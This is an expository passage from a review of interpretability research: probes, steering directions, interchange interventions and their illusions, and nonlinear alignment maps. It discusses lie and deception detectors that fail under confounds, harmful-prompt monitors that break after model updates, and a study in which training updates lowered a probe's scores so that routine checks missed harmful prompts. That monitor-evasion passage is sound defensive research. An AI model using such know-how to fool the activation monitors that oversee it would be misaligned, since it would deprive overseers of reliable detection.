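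There is a similar point about detectors. A model computes its activations from its input, so if $O$ is everything the model has read, $A$ its activations and $Y$ the outcome to predict, then, as Gao notes,

$$I(Y; A \mid O) = 0.$$

The activations contain nothing about the outcome that an ideal reader of the same text couldn't work out, but they hold the information in a form that a small classifier can use with little compute. A detector can therefore be valuable without meeting the condition for a learned world model, though its designers should compare it with a good classifier that reads the text.

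### When the data changes

The main objection to relying on decoding is that a correlation the model doesn't depend on may break without warning. Lie detectors are good examples. Von Klinski and colleagues tested eight earlier probes for truth, lies or deception on three language models that played characters with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. They counted an answer as a lie if it contradicted what the model says in its normal role as an assistant.

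Most of the probes seemed to work when every false answer came after an instruction to play a character and every true answer came after the normal instruction. With that setup, a probe could succeed by detecting the instruction. When von Klinski and colleagues put true and false answers after the same character instruction, several probes did worse than chance.

They then looked for what the probes had really learned. In one test, the model had to put the answer to a sum in square brackets. The correct answer to $7 + 6$ appeared as "(13)", which broke the rule, and a wrong answer appeared as "[11]", which followed it. The table gives AUROCs for ranking true answers above false ones in Llama 3.3 70B:

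| How the probe was trained | Different instructions | Same instruction | Brackets test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role-play scenarios (Goldowsky-Dill) | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.393 |
| Instructions to be honest or dishonest (Goldowsky-Dill) | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| Follow-up question "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| True and false replies to the same prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
| New probe | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

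An AUROC near zero means the probe reliably ranked the answers the wrong way round. These probes had mostly learned to detect whether the model was following instructions, which usually coincides with telling the truth.

The new probe is an ordinary linear classifier with better training data. Von Klinski and colleagues trained it on simple true and false statements, along with questions that came with instructions to give the wrong answer, so the probe had to learn the difference between telling the truth and obeying. Its perfect score on the brackets test is unsurprising, since they designed the training data with that problem in mind. The score of 0.976 with the same instruction is better evidence, because the training data contained none of the characters.

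Some people would say that a model playing a flat-earther isn't lying, and on that view a probe that tracks the character's beliefs hasn't failed. The brackets test is harder to dismiss because it involves only a wrong sum. Von Klinski and colleagues expect that other confounding properties remain. In Gemma 4, the "Did you lie?" probe did almost perfectly on the brackets test and two similar tests, but scored 0.171 when true and false answers followed the same character instruction.

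### When the model changes

Companies update their models often, and a probe trained on the old version may not work on the new one. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, found that storing a model's weights at lower precision did little harm to its probes, but further training often damaged them. Probes for private information degraded most, while probes for whether the model would refuse a request were fairly stable. Duan could repair the damaged probes without new labels by mapping the new model's activations back onto the old model's.

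Shire and Kim show that a probe can fail even if its AUROC hardly changes. They set thresholds to flag 1% of harmless prompts and then updated the model. In the worst of 18 comparisons, the share of harmless prompts flagged rose from 1.01% to 15.12%, while the AUROC fell by only 0.0058. In another comparison, the share of harmful prompts detected fell from 73.8% to 36.5%, with almost no change in AUROC.

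Suppose harmless prompts have normally distributed scores with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so a threshold of 2.33 flags 1% of them. If an update raises every score by 1.3, the same threshold flags every harmless prompt whose old score was above 1.03, which is about 15% of them. The scores of harmful prompts rise by the same amount, so the ranking and the AUROC do not change. In the real updates, the spread of the scores often changed too.

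Resetting the threshold using 1,000 stored harmless prompts returned the false-alarm rate to its target in all nine cases from the study's first phase. Duan's method of mapping the activations back preserved the ranking, but in Shire and Kim's tests it often left the false-alarm rate well off target.

### Would causal tests have prevented these failures?

Causal tests wouldn't have helped with the shifted thresholds. An experimenter could show that the old model used the probe's direction and still not know what scores the probe would give on the new model. To find out, she'd have to run harmless prompts through the new model, and their scores are all she needs to reset the threshold.

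Causal tests might not have caught the faulty lie detectors either. A model presumably uses information about whether it is following its instructions, so an edit along one of those probes' directions could well change its answers. The probe would then pass a causal test and still be a poor lie detector. A more careful experimenter would check whether the edit changed the truth of the answers or only whether they followed instructions. But she would need prompts where the true answer differs from the obedient one, and she could use those prompts to test the probe directly.

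The best evidence against treating decoding as enough comes from Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*. They tried to predict whether a model's answers would be correct on unfamiliar versions of five tasks. In one task, the model had to say whether an item's price fell between two limits, and the unfamiliar version gave the prices in lira instead of dollars. They first used DAS to find the subspaces that carried the key steps of the solution on familiar prompts. For each new prompt, they copied the contents of those subspaces into runs on familiar prompts and checked whether the model gave the same answer as it had to the new prompt. If it did, the answer probably came from the usual method and was more likely to be right. This method raised the average AUROC by 13.84% over earlier methods, including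 probes chosen without regard to what the model used.

This is a real advantage, but it may not extend to every detector. Huang and colleagues predicted the model's own success, which depends directly on how it reaches its answers, whereas whether a prompt asks for help with a cyberattack depends on the prompt. Their strongest method also needs a known step-by-step solution to the task, and nobody has one for recognising malicious requests. Because all the methods were trained only on familiar prompts, the comparison doesn't show how well an ordinary probe would have done with more varied training data. Such data was enough to fix von Klinski and colleagues' lie detector.

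Causal use may matter more when somebody is trying to defeat the detector. If a model doesn't use a direction, further training could change the scores along it without affecting the model's behavior. Shire and Kim trained updates that lowered the probe's scores for a targeted category of harmful prompt while keeping the model's other outputs close to normal. For one of the three categories they targeted, this reduced detection in three out of five training runs, and neither of their routine checks caught the change. A check on labelled harmful prompts from each category did catch it, although they designed that check after seeing the attack. So wider test data helped here too, but the defender had to know which categories to test. A direction the model needed for its ordinary work might have been harder to change, but their experiment doesn't settle this.

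## How far decodable information and causal effect come apart

Early evidence suggested that probes can find substantial information in a model's activations that the model doesn't use, which weakens the case for treating an accurate probe as good evidence of use and saving interventions for doubtful cases. In Elazar and colleagues' amnesic probing experiments, a probe's accuracy on a property did not predict how much worse BERT performed when that property was removed. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2021) trained models to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The models encoded linguistic properties that the task didn't require, in considerable part because their pretrained word vectors already contained them. In artificial tasks, models even encoded properties that varied at random in the training data.

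There is a gap between decodable information and causal effect, but its size is hard to measure. Researchers usually look for cases in which a probe succeeds and an edit has no effect, but an edit can fail even when the model uses the information.

### Reading directions and writing directions

A common causal test of a probe is to push the activation along the probe's own direction. To see how this can go wrong, suppose an activation has two coordinates,

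$$x_1 = s + n, \qquad x_2 = n,$$

where $s$ is $+1$ for a plural subject and $-1$ for a singular one, and $n$ is some other quantity that varies independently of $s$. A probe with direction $(1, -1)$ computes $x_1 - x_2 = s$, so it recovers the subject's number exactly. Suppose also that the model's preference for "are" over "is" equals $x_1 + x_2 = s + 2n$. The model uses $s$, because changing the subject from plural to singular while $n$ stays the same lowers this preference by 2.

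Take a plural subject with $n = 0.5$, and try to make it singular in two ways:

| Edit | Activation | Probe: $x_1 - x_2$ | Preference for "are": $x_1 + x_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | $(1.5, 0.5)$ | 1 | 2 |
| reflect along $(1, -1)$ | $(0.5, 1.5)$ | −1 | 2 |
| move by −2 along $(1, 0)$ | $(-0.5, 0.5)$ | −1 | 0 |

Both edits reverse the probe's answer, but only the edit along $(1, 0)$ changes the model's preference. A researcher who tried only the probe's direction would wrongly conclude that the model doesn't use number. A larger edit in that direction wouldn't help, because adding $\alpha(1, -1)$ changes the preference by $\alpha - \alpha = 0$ for any $\alpha$.

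The edit along the probe's direction fails because it changes $n$ as well as $s$. The point $(0.5, 1.5)$ is the activation for a singular subject with $n = 1.5$. The edit therefore lowers $s$ by 2 and raises $n$ by 1, and these changes cancel in $s + 2n$. The edit along $(1, 0)$ changes only $s$, as Harding's definition requires.

Neuroscientists met the same problem when they trained classifiers on brain recordings. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2014), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, mention a surgeon who must decide where to remove tissue, and who therefore needs to know where a cognitive function originates. A classifier's weights could mislead her. A sensor that picks up only noise can get a large weight if it helps to cancel the noise in other sensors, which is what $x_2$ does in the example. They distinguish a filter, the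 direction that best extracts a signal, from a pattern, the direction in which the data change when the signal changes. To get the pattern $a$ from a filter $w$, you multiply by the covariance of the data. If half the subjects are plural and $n$ has variance $v$, this gives

$$a = \text{Cov}(h)\,w = \begin{pmatrix} 1+v & v \\ v & v \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ -1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

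The difference between the mean activations for plural and singular subjects is $(2, 0)$, which points the same way. This is a good reason to steer with mean differences rather than probe weights.

The same distinction matters for erasure. Subtracting the component of $(1.5, 0.5)$ along the probe's direction gives $(1, 1)$, which leaves the model's preference at 2. LEACE does better because it measures $s$ with the filter and subtracts it along the mean difference. The result is $(0.5, 0.5)$, and the preference falls to 1, which is the part due to $n$.

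The damage from a poor direction depends on what the later layers compute. If they computed $x_1 - x_2$, the probe's direction would be the best one to push along. We usually can't predict the damage in advance, because what is noise to the probe may be information that the model needs for something else.

### How far apart the two directions are in language models

In real models, the angle between a probe's weights and its pattern can be large. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) measures the cosine of this angle for 150 probes, covering 25 tasks, three layers and two models. The cosine is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones, and it is 0.71 in the two-coordinate example. The median was 0.30 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.23 in Qwen 2.5 7B, while the pattern and the mean difference were nearly identical, with a cosine of 0.99.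 The weights were also less stable when the probes were refitted on different parts of the data.

Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, measured what this does to steering. They compared a range of directions,

$$w_\lambda \propto (\Sigma_W + \lambda I)^{-1} \Delta\mu,$$

where $\Delta\mu$ is the difference between the class means and $\Sigma_W$ is the covariance of the activations within each class. With a small $\lambda$ this is a probe that cancels shared variation, and as $\lambda$ grows it turns into the mean difference. In the two-coordinate example, if $n$ has variance 1, $w_\lambda$ is proportional to $(1 + \lambda, -1)$, which runs from $(1, -1)$ towards $(1, 0)$.

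Researchers tested directions for truthfulness and sentiment in three models with 8 to 12 billion parameters. Steering more strongly along a direction has larger effects, so they compared directions at strengths that changed the model's predictions on unrelated text by the same amount. The best probes had AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.98. The mean difference was a much worse probe, with AUROCs between 0.60 and 0.89, but it was usually better for steering. For truthfulness, steering along the best probe's direction changed the model's preference for true answers only 21% to 64% as much as steering along the mean difference. For sentiment, the two directions had about equal effects.

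Some intermediate directions steered sentiment 27% to 56% better than the mean difference, but most of this advantage disappeared when Sadeghi and Becker used the same texts for probing and steering. The more basic result was stable. In 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept, the best direction for steering was either at the mean-difference end or closer to it than the best direction for probing. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) describes a similar trend on Waterbirds, a set of bird photographs, where results improved steadily as the direction moved towards the mean difference.

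The gap between decodable information and causal effect in these experiments is considerable but not total. Even for truthfulness, the best probe's direction kept between a fifth and two thirds of the effect, so the complete cancellation in the two-coordinate example is an extreme case. But Sadeghi and Becker calculated their directions by formula, and a probe trained in the usual way on a small data set might be further from the mean difference.

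*AxBench* (2025), a benchmark for methods that find directions, tests detection and steering on the same 500 concepts, with 144 training examples and about 72 test examples for each. To test steering, the researchers take ten ordinary instructions per concept, try 14 strengths, choose the best strength on half of the instructions and score the method on the other half. This makes the comparison fair, since the best strength for one direction may be useless for another. According to Sadeghi and Becker, the results show that a trained probe and a mean difference can detect a concept equally well but still differ when used to steer the model.

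*Steering LLMs?* (2026) disputes the claim in AxBench's subtitle that simple baselines outperform sparse autoencoders. That disagreement is about which method finds the best directions, and it doesn't affect the point that a ranking by detection can differ from a ranking by steering.

A direction labelled a mean difference doesn't always steer better than probes. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) studies which of two conflicting instructions Llama 3.1 8B follows, for example when one asks for JSON and the other for plain text. The direction that separated the cases best, which the paper calls "IID mass-mean", steered badly, scoring 0.156 on the paper's measure of success and causing refusals and repetition. The average of four probes, one for each kind of conflict, scored above 0.65 in six of eight cases. "IID mass-mean" usually refers to a mean difference corrected for covariance,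 which would make it a filter and its failure less surprising. The success of the averaged probes is harder to explain. Perhaps averaging cancels the parts of each probe specific to one kind of conflict and keeps what they share.

### The features inside a truth probe

In the unreviewed preprint *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) divided a probe's direction into smaller parts and tested which parts mattered. They gave Gemma-2-9B-Instruct factual statements, told it to answer deceptively, and recorded whether it replied "True" or "False". Their truth probe separated true statements from false ones with an AUROC of 0.98. They then used a sparse autoencoder that had learned 16,384 features to split each activation into those features.

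They ranked the features by how closely each feature's direction $d_i$ aligned with the probe's weights $w$, measured by $|w \cdot d_i|$. They also ranked them by the gradient of the model's preference for "True" over "False", which measures how much that preference would change after a tiny change in the feature. Only 12 features were in the top 100 of both rankings, though just 0.6 would be expected by chance.

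Next, Tiwari and colleagues removed groups of features from the activations. Removing features that were high in both rankings reversed up to 27% of the model's answers. Removing the same number of features reversed 6% when they were high only in the probe's ranking, and 1% when they were chosen at random. The model still answered "True" or "False" every time, so the edits hadn't simply broken it.

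The 27% comes from the most favourable of the main settings, with 54 features. When the features were ranked on half of the statements and removed on the other half, removing the shared features reversed 12.2% of answers and removing the probe-only features reversed 8.5%. The shared features still had the larger effect, but the difference was much smaller.

The shared features also had an advantage, since Tiwari and colleagues chose them partly for their influence on the answer. A fairer comparison is with 16 features they chose without the gradient. These were the features that contributed most to the probe's score on actual inputs. A feature's contribution depends on how active it is as well as on its alignment with the probe. Removing these features reversed 17.6% of answers, compared with 6.1% for the 16 best-aligned features. Haufe and colleagues' formula similarly makes a probe's weights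 more informative by combining them with how the activations vary.

Removing the probe's whole direction reversed 18.1% of answers, so Gemma used at least part of what the probe found. The gap was between the whole direction and the features that contributed most to its weights. In one test, removing shared features reversed 90 of 800 answers, 86 of them from "True" to "False". Accuracy fell from 40% to 33%, so the edit did not make the answers more truthful. These results come from one probe at one layer of one model.

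### Almost perfect probes and inert edits in Pythia

The largest gap reported in this group of studies comes from Pythia, a family of models with published copies saved at many points during training. In *Lagged Coupling*, also an unreviewed preprint, Xun (2026) tested six Pythia models, with 160 million to 12 billion parameters, at eight points in training and on four kinds of task. Probes for the correct answer had an AUROC of at least 0.990 in every model from step 1,000 of 143,000 onward, the earliest point tested.

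Xun then added a vector of length one along the probe's direction, measured how much the correct token's score changed relative to that of the highest-scoring incorrect token, and compared this change with the effect of random vectors of the same length. In 43 of the 48 combinations of model and training step, the change was within two standard deviations of the average for random vectors, which Xun counts as no effect. The edit made the correct answer less likely in four cases early in training and more likely in one case. Chance alone would produce about two such exceptions.

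Xun concludes that the models represent the variable more and more strongly during training while the later computation uses it less and less. The evidence for declining use is weak because the edits followed the weights of a logistic probe, which is a filter. Xun defends this choice as the most direct push available and reports that stronger pushes had no effect either. But in the two-coordinate example, pushes of any strength along the probe's direction also have no effect, even though the model uses $s$.

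The models' own answers are also hard to explain if the models don't use the decodable information. Xun measured how well each model's output scores separated correct from incorrect answers. For the largest model, the AUROC rose from 0.524, barely above chance, at the start of training to 0.909 at the end. By then the model must have been using some information about the answer, even if it wasn't using the layer or direction that Xun edited. At step 1,000, however, the answer was almost perfectly decodable but hardly affected the output. This is fairly good evidence that the model wasn't using the information at that point, and it doesn't depend on the edits.

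The effects of the edits may also have been hard to detect. The largest effect in the study was 0.016, while Xun's estimates of the background noise were 0.029 and 0.033 for the two largest models. The size of the push relative to the activations also changed during training. In the largest model, the typical component along the probe's direction grew from 0.038 at step 1,000 to 2.16 at the end. A push of length one was therefore about 26 times the typical component at step 1,000 and less than half of it at the end.

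A poor direction may not fully explain the result, since Sadeghi and Becker's probes lost only part of their effect. Repeating Xun's experiment with mean differences would be a simple way to test this. A smaller replication of the original experiment with two OLMo 2 models gave similar but weaker results, which Xun classifies as weak support under rules fixed in advance.

Another study of Pythia gives some evidence that later layers may use what probes find. Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026), in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, trained probes for 12 linguistic properties in two of the smaller models. They then measured how sensitive the model's prediction error was to small changes along the directions each probe used. In about nine out of ten measurements from training step 64 onwards, the error was more sensitive to these directions than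 to those of probes trained on random labels, after adjusting for the number of directions.

Wang and colleagues warn that this isn't evidence that the model uses a property, because the same directions may carry other information correlated with it. They also studied different properties from Xun's, but their results show the same order of events. In one model, probes for subject–verb agreement improved fastest around step 300, while the model's own choice of verb forms improved fastest around step 1,400.

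### Other reasons for an edit to fail

Directions found by probes do sometimes have causal effects. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) fitted a direction that predicts whether an answer is correct and used it to steer a model on 617 new questions. The difference in results between the strongest pushes each way along this direction was 9.1 percentage points, compared with −0.8 for a random direction. In five other models, the fitted direction also had a larger effect than the controls, by at least 4 points.

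A probe's accuracy doesn't seem to be a good guide to which models will respond when their representations are pushed along the probe's direction. Jung, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs*, had models write stories and trained probes to predict what kind of event would come next. The probes' average precision was 0.754 in Gemma 4 and 0.701 in OLMo 3.1. In OLMo, a push along the probe's direction for social events, such as a change in a relationship, raised their share of the story's events by 17 points, and the opposite push lowered it by 24 points. In a smaller trial with Gemma, stronger pushes in either direction lowered the share, and the text often became repetitive or incoherent.

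The failure in Gemma is weak evidence about whether Gemma uses the information, because the direction was again a probe's weight vector and the edit ruined the text, leaving no useful outcome to measure. Jung and colleagues also point out that with only two models, they can't separate differences between the models from the effects of the choice of layer or method.

A null result can also occur because a behaviour is already at its limit. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) describes a probe that recovered the truth perfectly, while small pushes along its direction changed nothing. One of the models, which its developers had trained with rewards, gave no truthful answers in trials with a rival, either before the pushes or in 1,000 trials at each strength. The pushes could not have lowered this rate, and they might have made truthful answers much more probable without producing one, if the false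 answer started far enough ahead. Measuring the difference between the scores of the two answers, as Xun did, would avoid this problem. The small size of the pushes, at most 8.6% of the activation's typical length, could also explain the null result.

*Detection != Reliable Control* (2026), a study of empathy, rules out more of these explanations. Its probe directions were mean differences, so they should have been reasonable directions for steering too. The researchers checked that steering changed the text, and compared it with steering along random directions. They counted an effect as specific only if it changed the intended aspect of empathy more than the others and left the text coherent. Steering still shifted empathy scores at most partially. This is better evidence of a real gap between decodable information and causal effect than an edit along a probe's weights that has no effect.

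The researchers note that the direction that distinguishes empathetic texts when a model reads them may differ from the one that affects empathy in what it writes. They therefore also built directions from the model's own responses and tried steering with those.

### The layer and position of the edit

*Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* studies image models that count objects. It finds that some vectors contain decodable information but have little causal effect, while others have a causal effect but contain little decodable information. The experiments copied whole vectors from one image to another instead of pushing along a probe's weights, so a badly chosen direction can't explain the null results.

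Researchers trained a 12-layer transformer to count black squares and rectangles on a white grid, and it reached 100% accuracy. They then took an image with two objects, A and B, and made a second image by removing B and leaving A unchanged. When they copied A's vector from the middle layers of the two-object run into the one-object run, the model's answer changed from 1 to 2. The vector at A's position must have contained information about the rest of the image, even though linear probes could only weakly recover the total count from such vectors.

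The probe may have tested for the wrong information, so this may only look like causal influence without decodable information. The probe had to choose among ten exact totals, while the vector might encode something vaguer, such as whether there are other objects. Tests with more objects fit this idea. When the researchers removed two of three objects and copied in the remaining object's vector from the original run, the answer rose from 1 to 2 but never to 3.

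The opposite gap appeared at the classification position, an extra position from which the model computes its answer. By the middle layers, probes recovered the count there with more than 90% accuracy, but copying in the vector from another image didn't change the answer until the final layers. The paper suggests that attention is still adding information from the objects' positions in the middle layers. If so, later layers may overwrite the edit, as they did in Othello-GPT when Li and colleagues edited a disc at only one layer. The researchers could test this by copying the vectors at the classification position and the objects' positions together.

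In the final layers, the count was also decodable at the objects' positions but had no effect there, and by far the best explanation is that the model doesn't use it there. In a standard model of this kind, the answer depends only on the classification position after the last layer, so information at the other positions can't affect it. Similarly, a probe on the vectors for earlier words in a language model's last layer may be very accurate, but the information it finds there can't affect the next word. The same information may have had a large effect a few layers earlier, as it did in the counting model.

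## When an intervention gives the wrong answer

An edit along a probe's weights can miss information that a model uses. Edits also sometimes change the output through something that plays no part in the model's normal processing. The researcher then has what looks like causal proof that the model uses a representation when it doesn't.

### How a swap can create the effect it measures

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, describe how an interchange intervention can give the wrong answer. Swapping the value along a direction changes the output only if the source and base inputs have different values along that direction and the later layers respond to the change. They noticed that a direction can get these two properties from two unrelated components.

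Suppose an activation has two coordinates, $(a, b)$. The first tracks a concept: $a = 1$ when the concept is present and $a = -1$ when it is absent. Nothing later in the model depends on $a$. The output depends only on $b$, which is 0 for every natural input. Makelov and colleagues would call $a$ disconnected and $b$ dormant. The model can't be using this activation to handle the concept, because $a$ has no effect on the output and $b$ never varies on natural inputs.

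Now take the source $s = (1, 0)$ and the base $h = (-1, 0)$, and swap the component along $v = (1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$:

$$h + (v \cdot s - v \cdot h)\,v = (-1, 0) + \sqrt{2}\,\frac{(1, 1)}{\sqrt{2}} = (0, 1).$$

The output changes because $b$ is now 1. Swapping only $a$ gives $(1, 0)$, swapping only $b$ leaves $(-1, 0)$ unchanged, and swapping both gives the source. None of these swaps changes the output. The diagonal swap does because it takes the difference in $a$ and adds half of it to $b$.

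If a positive $b$ favours the answer that goes with the concept, the swap produces the result the researcher predicted. Distributed alignment search (DAS) could easily find such a direction, because it searches for directions that produce the predicted outputs. For a direction at angle $\theta$ to the first axis, the swap changes $b$ by $2\cos\theta\sin\theta$. This change is largest at 45 degrees, so the search would favour an equal mixture of the two coordinates.

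### The illusion in GPT-2

Makelov and colleagues looked for this effect in GPT-2 Small, an OpenAI model from 2019. The model had to complete sentences such as "Mary and John went to the shop, and John gave a book to", where the right answer is "Mary". Wang and colleagues had earlier found that attention in layers 7 and 8 passes on whether the repeated name came first or second, and that attention in later layers uses this to copy the other name. The feed-forward network in layer 8 seemed to contribute very little.

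That network computes 3,072 hidden values, and a matrix then turns them into the 768 numbers that the network adds to the running vector. At least 2,304 of the 3,072 hidden dimensions therefore have no effect on anything that follows, so the hidden layer has many disconnected directions.

They used DAS to find one direction for name position in these hidden values and another in the running vector after layer 8. To measure a swap, they took the difference between the model's scores for the right and wrong names and calculated how much of it the swap removed. Above 100%, the model prefers the wrong name on average. They then repeated each swap without the disconnected part of the direction. For the running vector, they counted a part as disconnected if the three attention heads that mainly copy the name can't read it. (An attention head is one of the units that make up a layer's attention.)

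| Swap | Preference removed | Answers changed to the wrong name |
|---|---|---|
| Feed-forward network: learned direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Feed-forward network: without the disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Feed-forward network: all hidden values | −8% | 0.0% |
| Running vector: learned direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Running vector: without the disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| Running vector: everything | 123.6% | 54.8% |

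In the feed-forward network, most of the effect depends on a part of the direction that can't influence the output, and swapping all the hidden values makes the model slightly more confident of the right name. This is expected from the two-coordinate example. In the running vector, the three swaps give similar results. The running vector is also a safer place to look, because everything that earlier layers contribute at that position must pass through it.

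Another possible explanation is that the feed-forward network contains two real representations of name position whose effects cancel. In the two-coordinate example, a swap along $(1, 1)$ sets $b$ to 1 and a swap along $(1, -1)$ sets it to −1, so one could describe the activation as containing two opposed signals. Makelov and colleagues think this explanation is unlikely. In the experiment that best supports their view, they ran DAS on the hidden values of a feed-forward network with random weights, then added the resulting change in its output to the output of the real network. The effect was even larger than before. A random network hasn't learned to represent name positions, so the swap must succeed because of the network's place in the model and the geometry of its hidden values.

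### Is it really an illusion?

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), whose group had developed DAS, reject the word "illusion". They regard these cases as ordinary facts about how networks spread information over many neurons.

Their main argument uses a tiny network that Makelov and colleagues had built as a demonstration. For an input $x$, its hidden values are $(x, 0, x)$, and its output is twice the second value plus the third, which equals $x$. If the input is 1, replacing the third value with the one from an input of 5 changes the output from 1 to 5. Swapping the component along $(1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$ instead gives hidden values of $(3, 2, 1)$, and the output is again 5. Makelov and colleagues count the third value as the real representation and this diagonal direction as the illusion.

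Wu and colleagues show that the supposedly real direction, $(0, 0, 1)$, can fail the same test. Only the part $(0, 0.4, 0.2)$ affects the output, and a swap using only this part gives 1.8 instead of 5, which loses 80% of the effect.

This result depends on whether the researcher first rescales $(0, 0.4, 0.2)$ to length one, as Makelov and colleagues did in their experiments. Wu and colleagues expect rescaling to increase the loss, but it removes the loss, and the output is 5 again. The diagonal direction then passes too, because only one direction in this network affects the output, $(0, 2, 1)$, and both directions reduce to it once their disconnected parts are removed. Without rescaling, both fail, and the diagonal keeps 40% of its effect while the supposedly real direction keeps only 20%. So Wu and colleagues are right that the test can't distinguish the two directions here.

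Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that if you rotate the axes of the hidden layer, the diagonal becomes the direction that carries $x$. The choice of which direction counts as real is therefore arbitrary in the tiny network. Rotating the axes is harder to justify in GPT-2, because the new axes would have to mix the feed-forward network's hidden values with the running vector.

Wu and colleagues also observe that natural activations usually vary in disconnected directions, so even a good representation will often have a disconnected part. This seems right, so finding such a part isn't enough to dismiss a result. The other evidence from GPT-2, especially the random weights, is more persuasive.

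They have two objections to the GPT-2 experiment. First, they argue that the experiment failed to find anything, because the swap changed only 4% of answers, whereas DAS had reached about 85% in the Alpaca model. Second, they argue that the percentage of preference removed can exaggerate an effect. If the probability of the right name falls from 0.505 to 0.5025, this percentage is about 50%, although the answer stays the same.

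GPT-2's preference was much larger than in that example, with the right name typically about 33 times as likely as the wrong one. Removing 46.7% of the difference in scores would reduce that ratio to about 6. Makelov and colleagues add that several components usually share a task, so three edits of this size would change the answer. The swap therefore had a substantial effect, but a researcher who required high interchange accuracy wouldn't have mistaken this direction for the model's main representation of name position.

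Makelov and colleagues also reported the illusion for facts, such as the location of the Eiffel Tower. Wu and colleagues' criticism of that experiment is convincing. DAS learned a new direction for each pair of facts, and the direction wasn't tested on other facts, so any direction that made the model give the source's answer would have counted as a success.

The two groups disagree less about GPT-2 than their language suggests. When Wu and colleagues ran DAS themselves, it scored 70% in the running vector and 4% in the feed-forward network's hidden values. Both groups conclude that GPT-2 stores the names' positions in the running vector and that the hidden values hardly matter.

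### Activations that the model never produces

In the two-coordinate example, the swap produced $(0, 1)$, which can't occur naturally because $b$ is otherwise always 0. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* shows that swaps often produce activations outside the model's normal range. Suppose that the natural activations for some class fill a disc of radius $r$ around the origin. A swap that takes the first coordinate from $(r, 0)$ and the second from $(0, r)$ gives $(r, r)$, whose distance from the origin is

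$$\sqrt{r^2 + r^2} = r\sqrt{2}.$$

This point lies outside the disc. Enough swaps will also produce a point outside any other shape, except a box whose sides line up with the axes. So swaps are sure to stay within the normal range only if each coordinate can take all its values whatever the others are.

The paper also measured the problem in real models by comparing natural activations with those produced by three methods: shifts along a mean difference, reconstructions by a sparse autoencoder, and swaps found by DAS. For all three, the edited activations differed from the natural ones more than the natural ones differed from each other.

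An unusual activation can be harmless. If the next layer multiplies the activation $h$ by a matrix $W$, adding a change $\delta$ with $W\delta = 0$ makes no difference, because $W(h + \delta) = Wh$. If the later layers depend only on whether a coordinate is positive, a value of 5 has the same effect as a value of 1. Some edits to Othello-GPT represented impossible boards, unlike anything in its training data, yet they gave some of the best evidence that the model uses its board representation.

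The paper identifies two ways in which an unusual activation can mislead. It may produce the expected output by activating a normally inactive part of the network, as in the subspace illusion, or it may change the model's behaviour in situations that the researcher doesn't test. A researcher who wants to explain the model's normal processing cares how an edit changes the output, but an engineer who only wants to change the output may not.

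Adding a term to the DAS training objective that keeps edited activations close to natural ones partly solves this problem. In a model with 7 billion parameters, the term reduced the gap between edited and natural activations without lowering interchange accuracy. The paper presents it only as a first step. Closeness is also an imperfect guide to harm, because a small change in one direction may affect later layers far more than a large change in another.

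### Matching any network to any algorithm

The directions in these examples are straight lines. The risk of a false positive grows much larger if the alignment map can be any invertible function. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that with no limit on the map, any algorithm for a task can match any network that solves the task. The proof assumes four other things:

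- The possible inputs form a countable set, as finite texts do.
- Different inputs produce different activations at every layer.
- At every layer, some activation produces each possible output.
- The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to stand for the steps of the algorithm.

Sutter and colleagues argue that these are reasonable assumptions for language models, although the second and third can fail in some cases.

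The agreement example gives a rough idea of why the theorem holds. Because every sentence has its own activation, a complicated enough map can identify the sentence, compute whether its subject is singular or plural, and put the answer in a separate coordinate. A researcher then replaces "plural" with "singular" in that coordinate. No natural activation combines "singular" with everything else about "The keys to the cabinet", so the map can translate this combination back into any spare activation for which the network outputs "is". The swap succeeds even if the network never uses grammatical number as a separate variable.

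To see whether researchers could find such maps in practice, Sutter and colleagues repeated the original DAS experiment on comparing two pairs of items. With linear maps, interchange accuracy was high in the early layers and much lower in the third, as in the original work. This drop would normally suggest that the network had stopped representing the two comparisons separately. With nonlinear maps, however, accuracy was close to perfect at every layer. The most complex map also scored over 80% on a network with random weights.

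They then tested Pythia models of 31 to 410 million parameters on the names task. Their algorithm first determines the order of the names and then picks the right one. Only the two largest models learned the task, but nonlinear maps could align the algorithm with every model. The alignment was perfect at every size when the models had random weights. The 410-million-parameter model began to learn the task at around training step 3,000, but the most complex map scored almost perfectly from the start of training.

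A random network has no method for choosing the right name, so if it gets a perfect score, the score must come from the map. This is very strong evidence that interchange accuracy is not sufficient when the map can be arbitrarily complicated.

The practical results are less extreme than the theorem. For the first task, an algorithm that begins by copying the first item scored about 50% with every kind of map. Sutter and colleagues think their nonlinear maps were too small to match it. In the names task, the alignment failed when they used different names for training and testing. The theorem guarantees that a suitable map exists, but not that anyone can learn it from limited data or that it will work on new inputs.

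Sutter and colleagues suggest restricting the map to linear functions when there is reason to think that the model encodes the relevant variables linearly. Linear maps followed the Pythia model's progress much more closely than nonlinear maps did, and came near a perfect score only after full training. Without a reason to assume linear encoding, researchers have to weigh the map's accuracy against its complexity, and nobody has a principled way to do so. Researchers who use probes had the same debate about how complex a probe should be and never settled it.

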